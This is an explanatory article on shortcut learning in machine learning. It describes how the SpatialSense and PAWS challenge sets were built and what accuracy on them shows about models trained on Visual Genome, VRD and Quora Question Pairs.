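# Out-of-distribution tests that break dataset shortcuts: what SpatialSense and PAWS measure and how far gains on them transfer

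## Why can a model pass a held-out test and still have learned the wrong rule?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "duplicate" or "not duplicate" to a pair of questions, or "cow" to a photograph. In machine learning, a classifier learns its rule from training data, which consists of examples with the correct labels attached. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. Many models are trained in two rounds. The first uses a very large general collection, such as the roughly three billion words of text behind BERT, a language model from Google. The second, called fine-tuning, is shorter and uses labelled examples of one task.

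A model could score well on its training data by memorising it. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and measure accuracy (the share of correct labels) on this held-out data. High held-out accuracy rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show which rule the model has learned, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and share its accidental patterns. If nearly every cow in a photo collection stands on grass, a model that detects grass will correctly label nearly all the held-out cows.

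Researchers therefore also test models on data in which these regularities fail. SpatialSense and PAWS, both from 2019, are two such test sets. SpatialSense covers spatial relations between objects in photographs, and PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share almost all their words.

### Stars, moons and decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" to bring together a problem that already had many names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". It introduces the idea with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than random guessing on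 pictures that broke the link between location and category, because it had learned where the object was and nothing useful about its shape.

At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on held-out pictures from the same generator can't show which one the model learned. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right basis for the answer, which is purely a human expectation. Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules as nested sets. Some of all conceivable rules fit the training data, some of those also work on held-out data from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the data change systematically. Held-out tests are designed to catch overfitting, in which a rule fits the training data but fails on held-out data. A shortcut passes these tests and fails only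 when the data change systematically.

Training often ends at the shortcut even when the intended rule is also available. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a few reasons. The training objective scores only the labels, not how the model reaches them. If the shortcut is easier to learn, optimisation tends to find it first. The shortcut can also be the better predictor in the data at hand, when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. The model's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

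### Two error rates

The distinction is easy to state exactly. Let P be the probability distribution that the training examples come from, and Q some other distribution over the same kinds of inputs and labels. Let f be the model's rule, and let the loss ℓ be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The two quantities of interest are expected losses:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

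R(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

R(f, P) is the in-distribution error and R(f, Q) is the out-of-distribution error. With this loss, each is one minus the corresponding accuracy. Held-out accuracy estimates 1 − R(f, P). A larger held-out set makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about R(f, Q).

A useful out-of-distribution test draws its examples from a different distribution, Q, but keeps the task the same. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues ask that a test also have a well-defined intended solution. Training on natural images and testing on white noise involves a shift, but there is no right answer for the model to find.

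A shortcut is then a rule with low R(f, P) and high R(f, Q), for some Q on which the intended rule still does well. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses the example of a standard dataset of land birds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant evidence and the bird's features would be the distraction.

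Shortcut learning is now defined more broadly and less consistently than it was in 2020. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026), a survey, treats it as reliance on "spurious correlations", which are associations between a label and some inessential feature of the input. The survey applies the idea well beyond image classifiers, for instance to reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training and tend to score longer answers higher whether or not they are accurate. Its formal definition requires that the inessential feature occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects to an earlier statement of this view because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right, since location predicts the category without exception in the star-and-moon pictures, and a definition of shortcuts should include that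 example.

### An error that costs 0.05%

A shortcut can lower accuracy on held-out data very little, as in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labeled by whether the two questions are duplicates. One shortcut is to treat any pair that shares many words as a paraphrase. This fails on pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which have the same bag of words (the same word counts, ignoring order) but different meanings.

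Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that only about 1,000 QQP pairs have identical bags of words, and that 20% of those are not paraphrases. A model that labels all 1,000 as paraphrases would be wrong on about 200 pairs, or 0.05% of the 400,000 pairs in QQP.

The general form of the calculation is useful. Divide the data into a slice on which the shortcut can fail and everything else. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, and the model errs on a fraction e of the slice and e′ of the rest, then

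R(f, P) = p·e + (1 − p)·e′

For QQP, p is 0.0025 and e is 0.2, so the slice contributes 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, to the error. A held-out set of 10,000 pairs would contain about five of these mistakes. If a model's true accuracy is near 90%, its measured accuracy will vary by roughly 0.3 percentage points between random samples of that size, six times the slice's contribution. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BERT fine-tuned on QQP reached 90.5% accuracy on the QQP test set. Nobody could tell from that figure whether BERT had classified all of these pairs correctly.

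The same figures show why training does so little to discourage the shortcut. A model that ignores word order must give both orderings the same answer, and "paraphrase" is the best answer for these pairs, right about 800 times and wrong about 200. Mastering word order could therefore raise accuracy under P by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The 0.05% covers only pairs that contain exactly the same words, each the same number of times. A model that relies on shared words will presumably also make mistakes on pairs that differ by a word or two. Zhang and colleagues don't count that wider group, but they say that few of QQP's non-paraphrases have high word overlap. The error from the shortcut on QQP is therefore somewhat above 0.05%, but probably still small.

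An out-of-distribution test changes both p, the share of test pairs where the shortcut applies, and e, the shortcut's error rate on those pairs. A test made only of the 1,000 same-word pairs in QQP would raise p to 1, but a rule that always calls such pairs paraphrases would still be right 80% of the time. To expose the rule properly, a test also needs many more same-word pairs with different meanings than QQP contains. If half the pairs had different meanings, the rule's error would be 50%. PAWS contains many such pairs, and the accuracy of the same BERT model drops to 33.5% on its Quora portion.

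### Blind baselines

The calculation above assumes that somebody has already thought of the shortcut. The basic way to check a dataset for shortcuts is to use a blind baseline, a model denied the information that the task needs. Experimenters remove the image from a question about an image, or the word order from a sentence, and measure how far the model's accuracy exceeds that of guessing. Any excess must come from a rule other than the intended one.

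Zhang and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model that uses words and adjacent word pairs but not longer-range word order. It scored 83.2% on the QQP test set, about seven points behind BERT, so most of the dataset can be solved with very little knowledge of sentence structure.

Researchers in both vision and language have long tested models with part of the input removed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces this method from early visual question answering, where researchers reported the scores of models that saw only the question, to natural language inference. In that task a model must judge whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first, and classifiers that read only the hypothesis score well above a baseline that always chooses the most common label. The paper also gives a recent example from VSI-Bench, a set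 of spatial questions about videos, generated from templates. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 further questions from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The 20.4-point gain is therefore not good evidence that the model learned to use the video, although it may have done so when the video was available.

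A high blind score, meaning one obtained without the images, can reflect general knowledge instead of a quirk in the dataset. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark of questions about images, with the images removed. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of MMMU's questions and tested it on the rest. It scored essentially no better than before this training, so the questions seem to contain few patterns to exploit. The same procedure added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench.

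A low blind score can also be misleading if the baseline hasn't been trained to pick up the dataset's patterns. Without training, the text-only model scored about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6-astra, a current model, passed only 4 of 522 visual reasoning tasks on all three attempts when images and video were removed. This suggests that the model can guess few of the answers from the wording, but it doesn't show how well a model could do after training on similar questions.

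A blind baseline can also reveal only shortcuts in the part of the input it receives. Removing the photograph cannot reveal that a model identifies a cow by the grass around it, because the cow and the grass are both removed. Detecting that shortcut would require removing the cow and keeping the grass.

### New domains, corrupted inputs and broken correlations

"Out-of-distribution" says only that Q differs from P. The difference itself is the shift, and tests in common use contain at least three kinds.

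Some tests move to a new domain. PACS contains the same classes of object in photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, and researchers train on some styles and test on another. Other tests corrupt the inputs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of degradation, such as noise and blur, to the standard test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A third kind of test breaks a correlation. The inputs look much like the training data, but a cue that used to go with the label no longer does, as when a waterbird appears on land. SpatialSense and PAWS are both tests of this third kind.

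*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites a different classification, which divides distribution shifts into diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, and correlation shift, where a spurious correlation changes or reverses. New styles and corrupted images would both count as diversity shift. Separating them is still useful in practice. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled out-of-distribution data and found that most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

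In practice the kinds overlap. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. The new hospitals were a new domain, and the correlation between token and diagnosis no longer held there.

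Data from a new domain can still leave a shortcut intact, however. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by extracting a phrase from a passage, all trained on one dataset, SQuAD. It ranked the models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts and by their accuracy on various question-answering datasets, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.70 for held-out SQuAD data, the in-distribution test, but only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, which earlier work had used as an out-of-distribution test. Models trained on the other datasets learned the same shortcuts, which partly explains the low agreement. The study covers one task and a modest set of models.

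The more direct approach is a challenge set, a test set built so that a named shortcut gives wrong answers. It can show how a model fails as well as how often. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses one for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its training data, certain visual cues always accompany certain tasks, and its out-of-distribution test pairs each cue with a different task. The paper reports the success rate and how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The second measure helps distinguish a robot that ignores its instructions from a clumsy one, which may fail just as often but won't keep attempting the task that matches the cue.

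## How was SpatialSense built, and what did it show about image models?

A spatial relation states where one object is relative to another, such as "vase on table" or "chair behind person". Vision researchers treat it as a triple of subject, predicate and object. Before SpatialSense, two datasets were widely used to train and test models on such triples. *Visual Genome* (2016) introduced a large collection of photographs in which crowd workers described objects and their relationships and wrote questions about the scenes. VRD, from *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (2016), has 5,000 images with 37,993 relationships, formed from 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates. About half of the relationships in Visual Genome and two thirds of those in VRD are spatial.

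In *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) found that many of these relations are easy to guess. In Visual Genome, 66% of the spatial relations place one object "on" another, so a program that always answered "on" would be right about two thirds of the time without using the photographs. Of the relations that involve a table, 89.37% have something on the table.

Both datasets list only true relations, and only some of those in each photograph. Researchers therefore usually scored models by Recall@K, the share of an image's listed relations that appear among the model's K most confident predictions. This metric treats a correct relation that no annotator listed the same as a false one. A model that often predicts false relations can still score well, as long as the listed ones are among its top K.

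One earlier remedy was UnRel, a dataset of unusual relations such as "car under elephant". Peyre and colleagues built it by listing triples in advance and annotating every instance. Thinking up unusual relations by hand is slow, which limited UnRel to 76 distinct triples. For SpatialSense, Yang and colleagues instead paid people to look through ordinary photographs for relations that a simple program would get wrong, which produced 13,229 distinct triples.

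### Fooling the robot

An annotator can choose from eight photographs, and so avoid those with too few objects. The interface specifies whether the relation should be true or false. The annotator clicks on two objects, types their names and picks one of nine predicates: "on", "in", "under", "above", "behind", "next to", "in front of", "to the left of" and "to the right of".

A program called the robot in the paper then uses the two names, the predicate and the coordinates of the two clicks, but not the photograph, to predict whether the relation is true. The annotator is finished if the prediction is wrong. Otherwise, the interface shows whether the names, the positions or both led to the correct answer, and the annotator tries again. In the paper's illustration, the annotator has to supply a false relation and proposes "stove on fridge". The robot correctly predicts "false", so the annotator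 has to propose a more plausible false relation.

The robot consists of two small neural networks, both blind baselines. The language-only model turns the object names into word vectors, lists of numbers that represent a word's typical use, and combines them with a code for the predicate. The 2D-only model combines the same code with the click coordinates instead. The robot's output is the average of the two models' outputs.

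The paper's supplement gives scores for "microwave oven on counter", where a positive score means that the relation probably holds. The language-only model outputs 1.54 and the 2D-only model outputs −3.01. The combined score is −1.47, which is the sum of the two rather than their average (about −0.74). Both are negative, so the robot's prediction is "false". If the oven is on the counter, an annotator who needed a true relation has succeeded.

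In that case the language-only model would have been right by itself. A relation can enter the dataset when only one cue is misleading, as long as that cue is strong enough to outweigh the other. The procedure therefore doesn't make either cue useless, which is probably one reason blind baselines still do better than guessing on the finished dataset.

After the robot fails, other crowd workers verify the relation and draw a bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle that contains an object) around each of the two objects. Verification matters because cheating is the easiest way to beat the robot. For example, an annotator asked for a false relation could submit an obviously true one, and the robot's correct prediction would then count as an error.

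This kind of cheating had already come up in the project that inspired the method. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid crowd workers up to 50 cents for each web page that a hate-speech classifier got wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second version gave instant feedback, and workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than hate speech that it missed. Some also insisted that correct classifications were wrong. Splitting the task into two requests, one for each kind of error, fixed much of this. In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages beat the hate-speech classifier, while the usual way of sampling its output found errors in 9% of cases. SpatialSense uses both instant feedback and separate requests.

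### Why the robot had to change

Yang and colleagues first trained the robot on 7,850 relations collected without an adversary. If they had never updated it after that, the annotators could have created a new shortcut. Suppose the first robot predicted "true" for "cup on table" wherever the cup was. An annotator who noticed this could keep finding photographs in which the cup was somewhere else and submitting "cup on table" as a false relation. The dataset would then contain many false instances of "cup on table", and a new model trained on it could learn to answer "false" from the words alone.

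To prevent this, the researchers occasionally retrained the robot on all the data collected so far. After seeing the many false instances of "cup on table", the robot would predict "false", so the trick would no longer work. Some patterns may have built up between retrainings, and the paper doesn't say how often the researchers retrained the robot.

The finished dataset has 17,498 relations on 11,569 images. Of these images, 10,180 come from Flickr and 1,389 are indoor scenes from NYU Depth, a dataset that also records how far each point is from the camera. Annotators could type any object name, and they used 3,679 different names, 2,139 of them only once. For each of the nine predicates, exactly half the relations are true, so a model that is given only the predicate or always answers "true" can do no better than 50% accuracy.

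### To the left of a car that faces the camera

Many of the relations that beat the robot depend on whose left and right the annotator means. For example, a parked car might face the camera in a photograph 600 pixels wide, with its centre 250 pixels from the left edge and a person beside it centred at 430 pixels. When the interface asks for a true relation, the annotator might enter "person to the left of car", meaning the car's own left, which is on the right of the image.

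Yang and colleagues measure horizontal position as the difference between the two centres divided by the image width. The value is positive when the subject is further right. In this example, it is (430 − 250)/600 = +0.30. In VRD and Visual Genome, the sign is nearly enough to tell left from right, since subjects "to the left of" something have negative values and those "to the right of" it have positive ones. A 2D-only model trained on such relations would therefore predict that "person to the left of car" is false.

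But the car has its own left side. A driver looking through the windscreen faces the camera, so the driver's left is on the right of the photograph, where the person is standing. Relative to the car, the relation is true and the robot is wrong. The annotators used this kind of example so often that the positions for "left" and "right" in SpatialSense largely overlap. To get such a case right, a model has to work out from the pixels which way the car is facing.

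This makes some relations ambiguous, because whether they are true depends on the frame of reference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, use a similar scene, with a ball, a car and a woman looking on. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's own. Linguists call the car's own frame of reference "intrinsic" and a viewer's frame "relative", although the SpatialSense paper uses "relative" for the car's. English speakers tend to favour the viewer's frame when none is specified. On that reading, the person in the photograph is to the right of the car and the annotator's relation is false. The data files released by Yang and colleagues record the names, click points, boxes and a true-or-false label for each relation, but not the frame of reference.

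Errors on left and right are therefore hard to attribute, since a model may have misread the scene or guessed the wrong frame of reference. Human accuracy is lower for "to the left of" (88.8%) than for any other predicate, which suggests that people notice the ambiguity too. In *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations between Objects?*, Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024) relabelled part of the dataset with left and right always taken from the viewer's side. A model given only the bounding boxes then scored 92% on "left" and 94% on "right". Following a stated frame is still a real skill, and current models haven't mastered it. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that vision-language models often use the camera's viewpoint when a question asks for someone else's.

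### The same task without the robot

Yang and colleagues measured what the adversarial procedure contributed by comparing SpatialSense with a dataset they call SpatialNaive. Annotators proposed its true relations without having to beat a robot. A program generated the false relations at random, and people checked that they were false. SpatialNaive has 7,850 relations, half true and half false, the same number the robot was first trained on. The researchers drew a sample from SpatialSense with the same number of relations for each predicate, then trained and tested blind baselines on each dataset separately.

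The language-only model scored 69.2% on SpatialNaive and 56.4% on SpatialSense, while the 2D-only model scored 71.3% and 65.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so each model's margin above 50% is more informative than its raw score. The language-only model's margin fell by two thirds, from 19.2 points to 6.4, and the 2D-only model's fell by less than a third, from 21.3 points to 15.2. The procedure therefore weakened the cue from object names much more than the cue from positions.

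The comparison doesn't isolate the robot's effect, because the false relations also came from a different source. A random false relation is often absurd, and a model can reject "street on cup" from the words alone. People writing false relations for a photograph would probably produce more plausible ones even without a robot to fool, so some of the drop may come from having people write them. A cleaner experiment would have had people write both sets of false relations, one with the robot and one without.

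The 2D-only model's remaining success may come partly from having more information than the robot. The robot was given only two click points, whereas the model in these experiments was given bounding boxes, which also show each object's size and how far the two overlap. An annotator who beat the robot therefore did not necessarily beat the model.

### 71.1% against 71.3%

The main experiment tested five published image models for visual relationships. Yang and colleagues adapted each one to answer "true" or "false" for a given relation, and supplied the correct object names and bounding boxes so that failures to find or identify the objects would not affect the score. They also tested the two blind baselines, now trained on the full training data, and a weighted average of the two, with 80% on the position baseline and 20% on the name baseline.

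| Model | Receives the photograph | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-only | no | 60.1 |
| 2D-only | no | 68.8 |
| Language + 2D | no | 71.1 |
| PPR-FCN | yes | 66.3 |
| Vip-CNN | yes | 67.2 |
| Peyre and colleagues' model | yes | 67.5 |
| VTransE | yes | 69.4 |
| DRNet | yes | 71.3 |
| Humans | yes | 94.6 |

Three of the five image models scored below the 2D-only baseline. The best, DRNet, scored 0.2 points above the combined baseline. The human figure comes from a majority vote on each relation, using 10,205 answers from crowd workers. Before the vote, the researchers excluded anyone who answered "yes" more than 80% of the time.

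A gap of 0.2 points is too small to mean anything on a test of this size. *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes* (2022), a thesis that uses the same data, gives the split as 13,876 relations for training and 3,622 for testing, so 0.2 points is about seven relations. An accuracy near 71% measured on 3,622 relations has a standard error of

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 3,622) ≈ 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. Each of the two scores could easily be a point higher or lower on another test set from the same source.

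Both models answered the same questions, so a more precise comparison uses only the d relations on which their answers differed. The rest don't affect the lead. If the two models were equally good, each would be right on about half of those d relations, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √d. A lead of seven would reach two standard deviations only if d were 12 or less. The paper doesn't report d for this pair, but it must be much larger. Even Vip-CNN and the 2D-only baseline, whose errors overlap more than those of any other pair in the paper, differ on about 630 relations. If d were that size, the standard deviation would be 25 relations, and a lead of seven could easily arise by chance.

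Training adds further noise because a model's accuracy depends on its random initialisation. When Wen and colleagues trained DRNet on the original SpatialSense five times, its average accuracy over the nine predicates had a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

None of this affects the comparison with people, because DRNet scores 23 points below them, roughly thirty times the standard error. Incorrect labels can't explain much of that gap either, since people working from the same photographs agreed with the labels 94.6% of the time.

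### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models with equal accuracy can fail on different relations. DRNet might have used the photograph to solve some relations that the baselines get wrong, while failing on others that they get right. To check this, Yang and colleagues listed each model's result on every test relation, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and computed the correlation between every pair of lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models fail on exactly the same relations, and a correlation of 0 would mean that knowing where one model fails doesn't help predict where the other does.

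The two blind baselines, one using only names and the other only 2D positions, had a correlation of 0.04, so they fail on almost unrelated sets of examples. Every image model correlated with the 2D-only baseline, from 0.31 for VTransE to 0.60 for Vip-CNN.

The size of that last figure is easier to judge in numbers of relations. Vip-CNN is wrong on 32.8% of the test relations and the 2D-only baseline on 31.2%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.328 × 0.312 = 10.2% of the test. A correlation of ρ adds ρ times the product of the two standard deviations:

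0.102 + 0.60 × √(0.328 × 0.672 × 0.312 × 0.688) ≈ 0.233

Vip-CNN and a model that never receives the photograph are both wrong on about 23% of the relations, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. The second model also makes about 71% of Vip-CNN's mistakes. Because each question has only two possible answers, the models give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Overall, they agree on about 83% of the test, compared with the 56% expected from independent errors.

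DRNet's errors have a correlation of 0.43 with those of the 2D-only baseline, and the same arithmetic gives a more favourable result than the comparison at the top of the table. The two models differ on about 870 relations, and DRNet leads by about 90, or three standard deviations, so it is better than a model that uses only positions. But DRNet also receives the object names, and its lead disappears when the baseline receives them as well. DRNet's errors correlate with those of the language-only baseline too, at 0.22.

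Yang and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that these models rely on positions and names instead of visual reasoning. Shared errors are weaker evidence than this suggests. In *Beyond accuracy*, a paper on comparing the errors of people and neural networks, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Some relations may be hard for any model. A lamp that appears right beside a sofa in the photograph but stands several metres behind it will mislead both a model that uses only the boxes and one that examines the pixels carefully but judges depth badly. Wrong or ambiguous labels also produce shared errors, because every model that gives the sensible answer is marked wrong.

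To test more directly whether DRNet relies on the image, Wen and colleagues replaced each test image in their relabelled data with a random one and left the boxes as they were. Only 2.3% of DRNet's answers changed. Many more would have changed if DRNet judged relations from the pixels, so Yang and colleagues' interpretation looks right, at least for DRNet.

The scores for individual predicates are weak evidence that DRNet makes some use of the image. It scored 4.7 points higher than the combined baseline on "behind", where depth matters, but 8.3 points lower on "to the right of". Each predicate has only a few hundred test relations, so differences of this size are partly noise.

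### What happens to a rule learned elsewhere

All of these results are in-distribution. The code published by Yang and colleagues trains the image models on SpatialSense's own training and validation data, and the test relations come from the same annotators, robot and kinds of photograph. In the previous section's notation, the 71.3% estimates 1 − R(f, P), where P is SpatialSense. It shows that these models found little to use beyond names and positions, even when those cues were weak in the training data. These results don't measure how well a model does when it is trained on data with strong cues and tested on data where those cues fail.

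In a second experiment, limited to blind baselines, Yang and colleagues trained language-only and 2D-only models on VRD or Visual Genome and tested them on SpatialSense. The task had to change because neither of the older datasets contains false relations. The models instead received two objects from a true relation and chose which of nine predicates connected them, so a uniform random guess would be right 11% of the time. The researchers discarded non-spatial relations, merged predicates such as "park on" and "lying on" into "on", and cut the older datasets to match the number of true relations in SpatialSense.

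Each cell below gives the accuracy of the language-only model and then that of the 2D-only model, in per cent.

| Training data | Tested on VRD | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on SpatialSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRD | 66.9 / 59.6 | 45.2 / 53.2 | 30.6 / 39.9 |
| Visual Genome | 50.8 / 38.2 | 76.0 / 65.3 | 36.1 / 33.8 |

The language-only model trained on VRD fell from 66.9% on VRD's own test data to 30.6% on SpatialSense. The one trained on Visual Genome fell from 76.0% to 36.1%. The 2D-only models lost 20 and 32 points. Unlike the image models' results, these are out-of-distribution.

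Some of the drop would have happened with any new dataset. The experiment follows a method from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which trained detectors and classifiers for cars and people on each of six image collections and tested them on all six. For recognising images that contain cars, average performance was 53.4 when the training and test data came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not, although none of the collections was designed to be adversarial. In the table, the language-only model trained on VRD loses 22 points on Visual Genome, another ordinary dataset, and 36 on SpatialSense. When trained on Visual Genome, it loses 25 points on VRD and 40 on SpatialSense. In both cases, the drop on SpatialSense is about 15 points larger than the drop on the other ordinary dataset.

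A language-only model trained on SpatialSense's own true relations reached just 39.8% on its test data, and a 2D-only model reached 43.4%. On average, models trained this way lost no accuracy when tested on the older datasets. The language-only model trained on Visual Genome scored 36.1% on SpatialSense, only about four points below the one trained on SpatialSense itself. Most of its 40-point fall therefore comes from SpatialSense's object names carrying less information about the predicate, which limits any language-only model. A smaller part comes from wrong associations it learned in Visual Genome. The gap is larger for the model trained on VRD, at about nine points.

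Object names and positions in SpatialSense are thus weak predictors of the answer, but they aren't systematically misleading. "Cup" and "table" still go with "on" more often than expected by chance, though much less reliably than in Visual Genome.

The paper reports no matching experiment for the image models, such as training DRNet on Visual Genome and testing it on SpatialSense. A model trained that way would probably have lost a large share of its accuracy too, since few of DRNet's answers depended on the photograph in the later image-swapping test, but this is an inference from the behaviour of the blind baselines.

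## How was PAWS built, and why did models trained on Quora questions score below chance?

People find the hard examples in SpatialSense. For PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), Zhang and colleagues used software to generate the examples and people to check them. A pair qualifies because its two sentences share nearly all their words, whether or not any model gets it wrong, so PAWS needs no classifier like SpatialSense's robot.

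The source sentences come from QQP and Wikipedia, and two programs turn them into pairs. One rearranges a sentence's words, which usually changes the meaning, and the other translates the sentence into German and back, which usually preserves it. PAWS needs both pairs that match in meaning and pairs that don't, because a model that always gave the same answer could pass a test with only one kind.

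### Swapping New York and Florida

The word-swapping program first tags each word with its part of speech. A second tool tags names of people, places and organisations, and these tags replace the parts of speech when the tool's confidence is above 95%. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes noun, preposition, location, preposition, location, with "New York" as a single unit.

This sequence of tags is a template. The program refills it from left to right with the units of the original sentence, using each one once and only in a slot with the matching tag. "Flights" has to go first, since it is the only noun. If "from" and "to" carry the same tag, there are two ways to place the prepositions and two ways to place the locations, which gives four sentences:

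- flights from New York to Florida (the original)
- flights from Florida to New York
- flights to New York from Florida
- flights to Florida from New York

The last one means the same as the original, and the middle two reverse the trip. Some tag sets give "to" its own tag, which leaves only the first two possible. Without the template, the five units could appear in 120 orders, most of them gibberish.

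Long sentences have too many fillings to try them all, so the program uses beam search. At each slot it extends the partial sentences it has kept so far, scores them with a language model and keeps the best 100. The language model, trained on a billion words, assigns a probability to any string of words, and fluent strings get higher probabilities. At the end, the program takes the best complete sentence s′ other than the original s. It keeps the pair if

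log p(s′) ≥ log p(s) − 3.0

With natural logarithms, this threshold requires the new sentence to be at least e⁻³, or about a twentieth, as probable as the original. Zhang and colleagues picked 3.0 by hand to balance the quality of the sentences against their number. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" gave "Can a good person become bad?", which is just as natural. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a pair. The rest had no valid rearrangement or none that scored well enough. Many early pairs only turned "A and B" into "B and A", so the researchers removed 99% of those.

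The language model measures only fluency, so people had to label whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. They judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases.

### Through German and back

To get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues took the five best German translations of a sentence and then the five best English translations of each of those, which gave up to 25 new versions. They chose German because the translations were good and it produced more word reordering than other languages did.

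Two measurements then decide which versions are useful. The first is word overlap, defined as the cosine similarity between the two sentences' word counts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that word i appears in each sentence, it is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Swapped pairs have a similarity of exactly 1, and back translations need at least 0.9. One pair in the paper changes "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians" only by replacing "formed" with "founded". Each sentence has ten distinct words, nine of which appear in both, so the similarity is 9/(√10 · √10) = 0.9 and the pair just passes. A second replacement would have lowered it to 0.8.

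The second measurement is the inversion rate, which captures how much the word order changed. If you write the two sentences one above the other and draw a line from each word to its counterpart, the inversion rate is the share of pairs of lines that cross. For "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights to Florida from New York", there are six lines and therefore 15 pairs. The lines for "from", "New" and "York" each cross the lines for "to" and "Florida", and no others cross. Six pairs cross, so the inversion rate is 6/15 = 0.4.

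For "flights from Florida to New York", which reverses the trip, the same calculation gives 5/15, or about 0.33. The pair whose meanings differ has the lower inversion rate, so the rate is useful for finding reordered sentences but not for labelling them.

Zhang and colleagues sampled the back translations so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02. This is a loose requirement, because two 20-word sentences with the same words have 190 pairs of lines, and four crossings are enough to meet it. The rest need not be reordered at all. The Erikson pair, for example, has an inversion rate of zero. So some paraphrases in PAWS differ by a word or two but not in word order.

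### Five raters and a rule for free labels

Human annotators checked the swapped sentences in two rounds. In the first, they saw each new sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". Annotators did not check back translations in this round because the translation system's output was already fluent.

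In the second round, five raters independently judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the label, which removed 1,660 of the 14,325 swapped Quora pairs. One removed pair combined a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music with the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters called it a non-paraphrase and two called it a paraphrase.

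Among the Quora pairs that remained, individual raters agreed with the majority 95.8% of the time. Each pair had either four or five of its five votes for the majority label, so about 79% of the pairs were unanimous and about 21% had one dissenter. The filter removed borderline cases such as the music question, so the dataset is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

Back translation has the opposite imbalance to swapping. Of 26,897 back-translated pairs, raters judged 94.9% to be paraphrases. Simply mixing the two sources would have tied the label closely to the generator. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recombined the pairs, as in this example:

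| Sentence | Source | Same meaning as A? |
|---|---|---|
| A: flights from New York to Florida | original | – |
| B: flights from Florida to New York | word swapping | no |
| C: flights to Florida from New York | back translation | yes |

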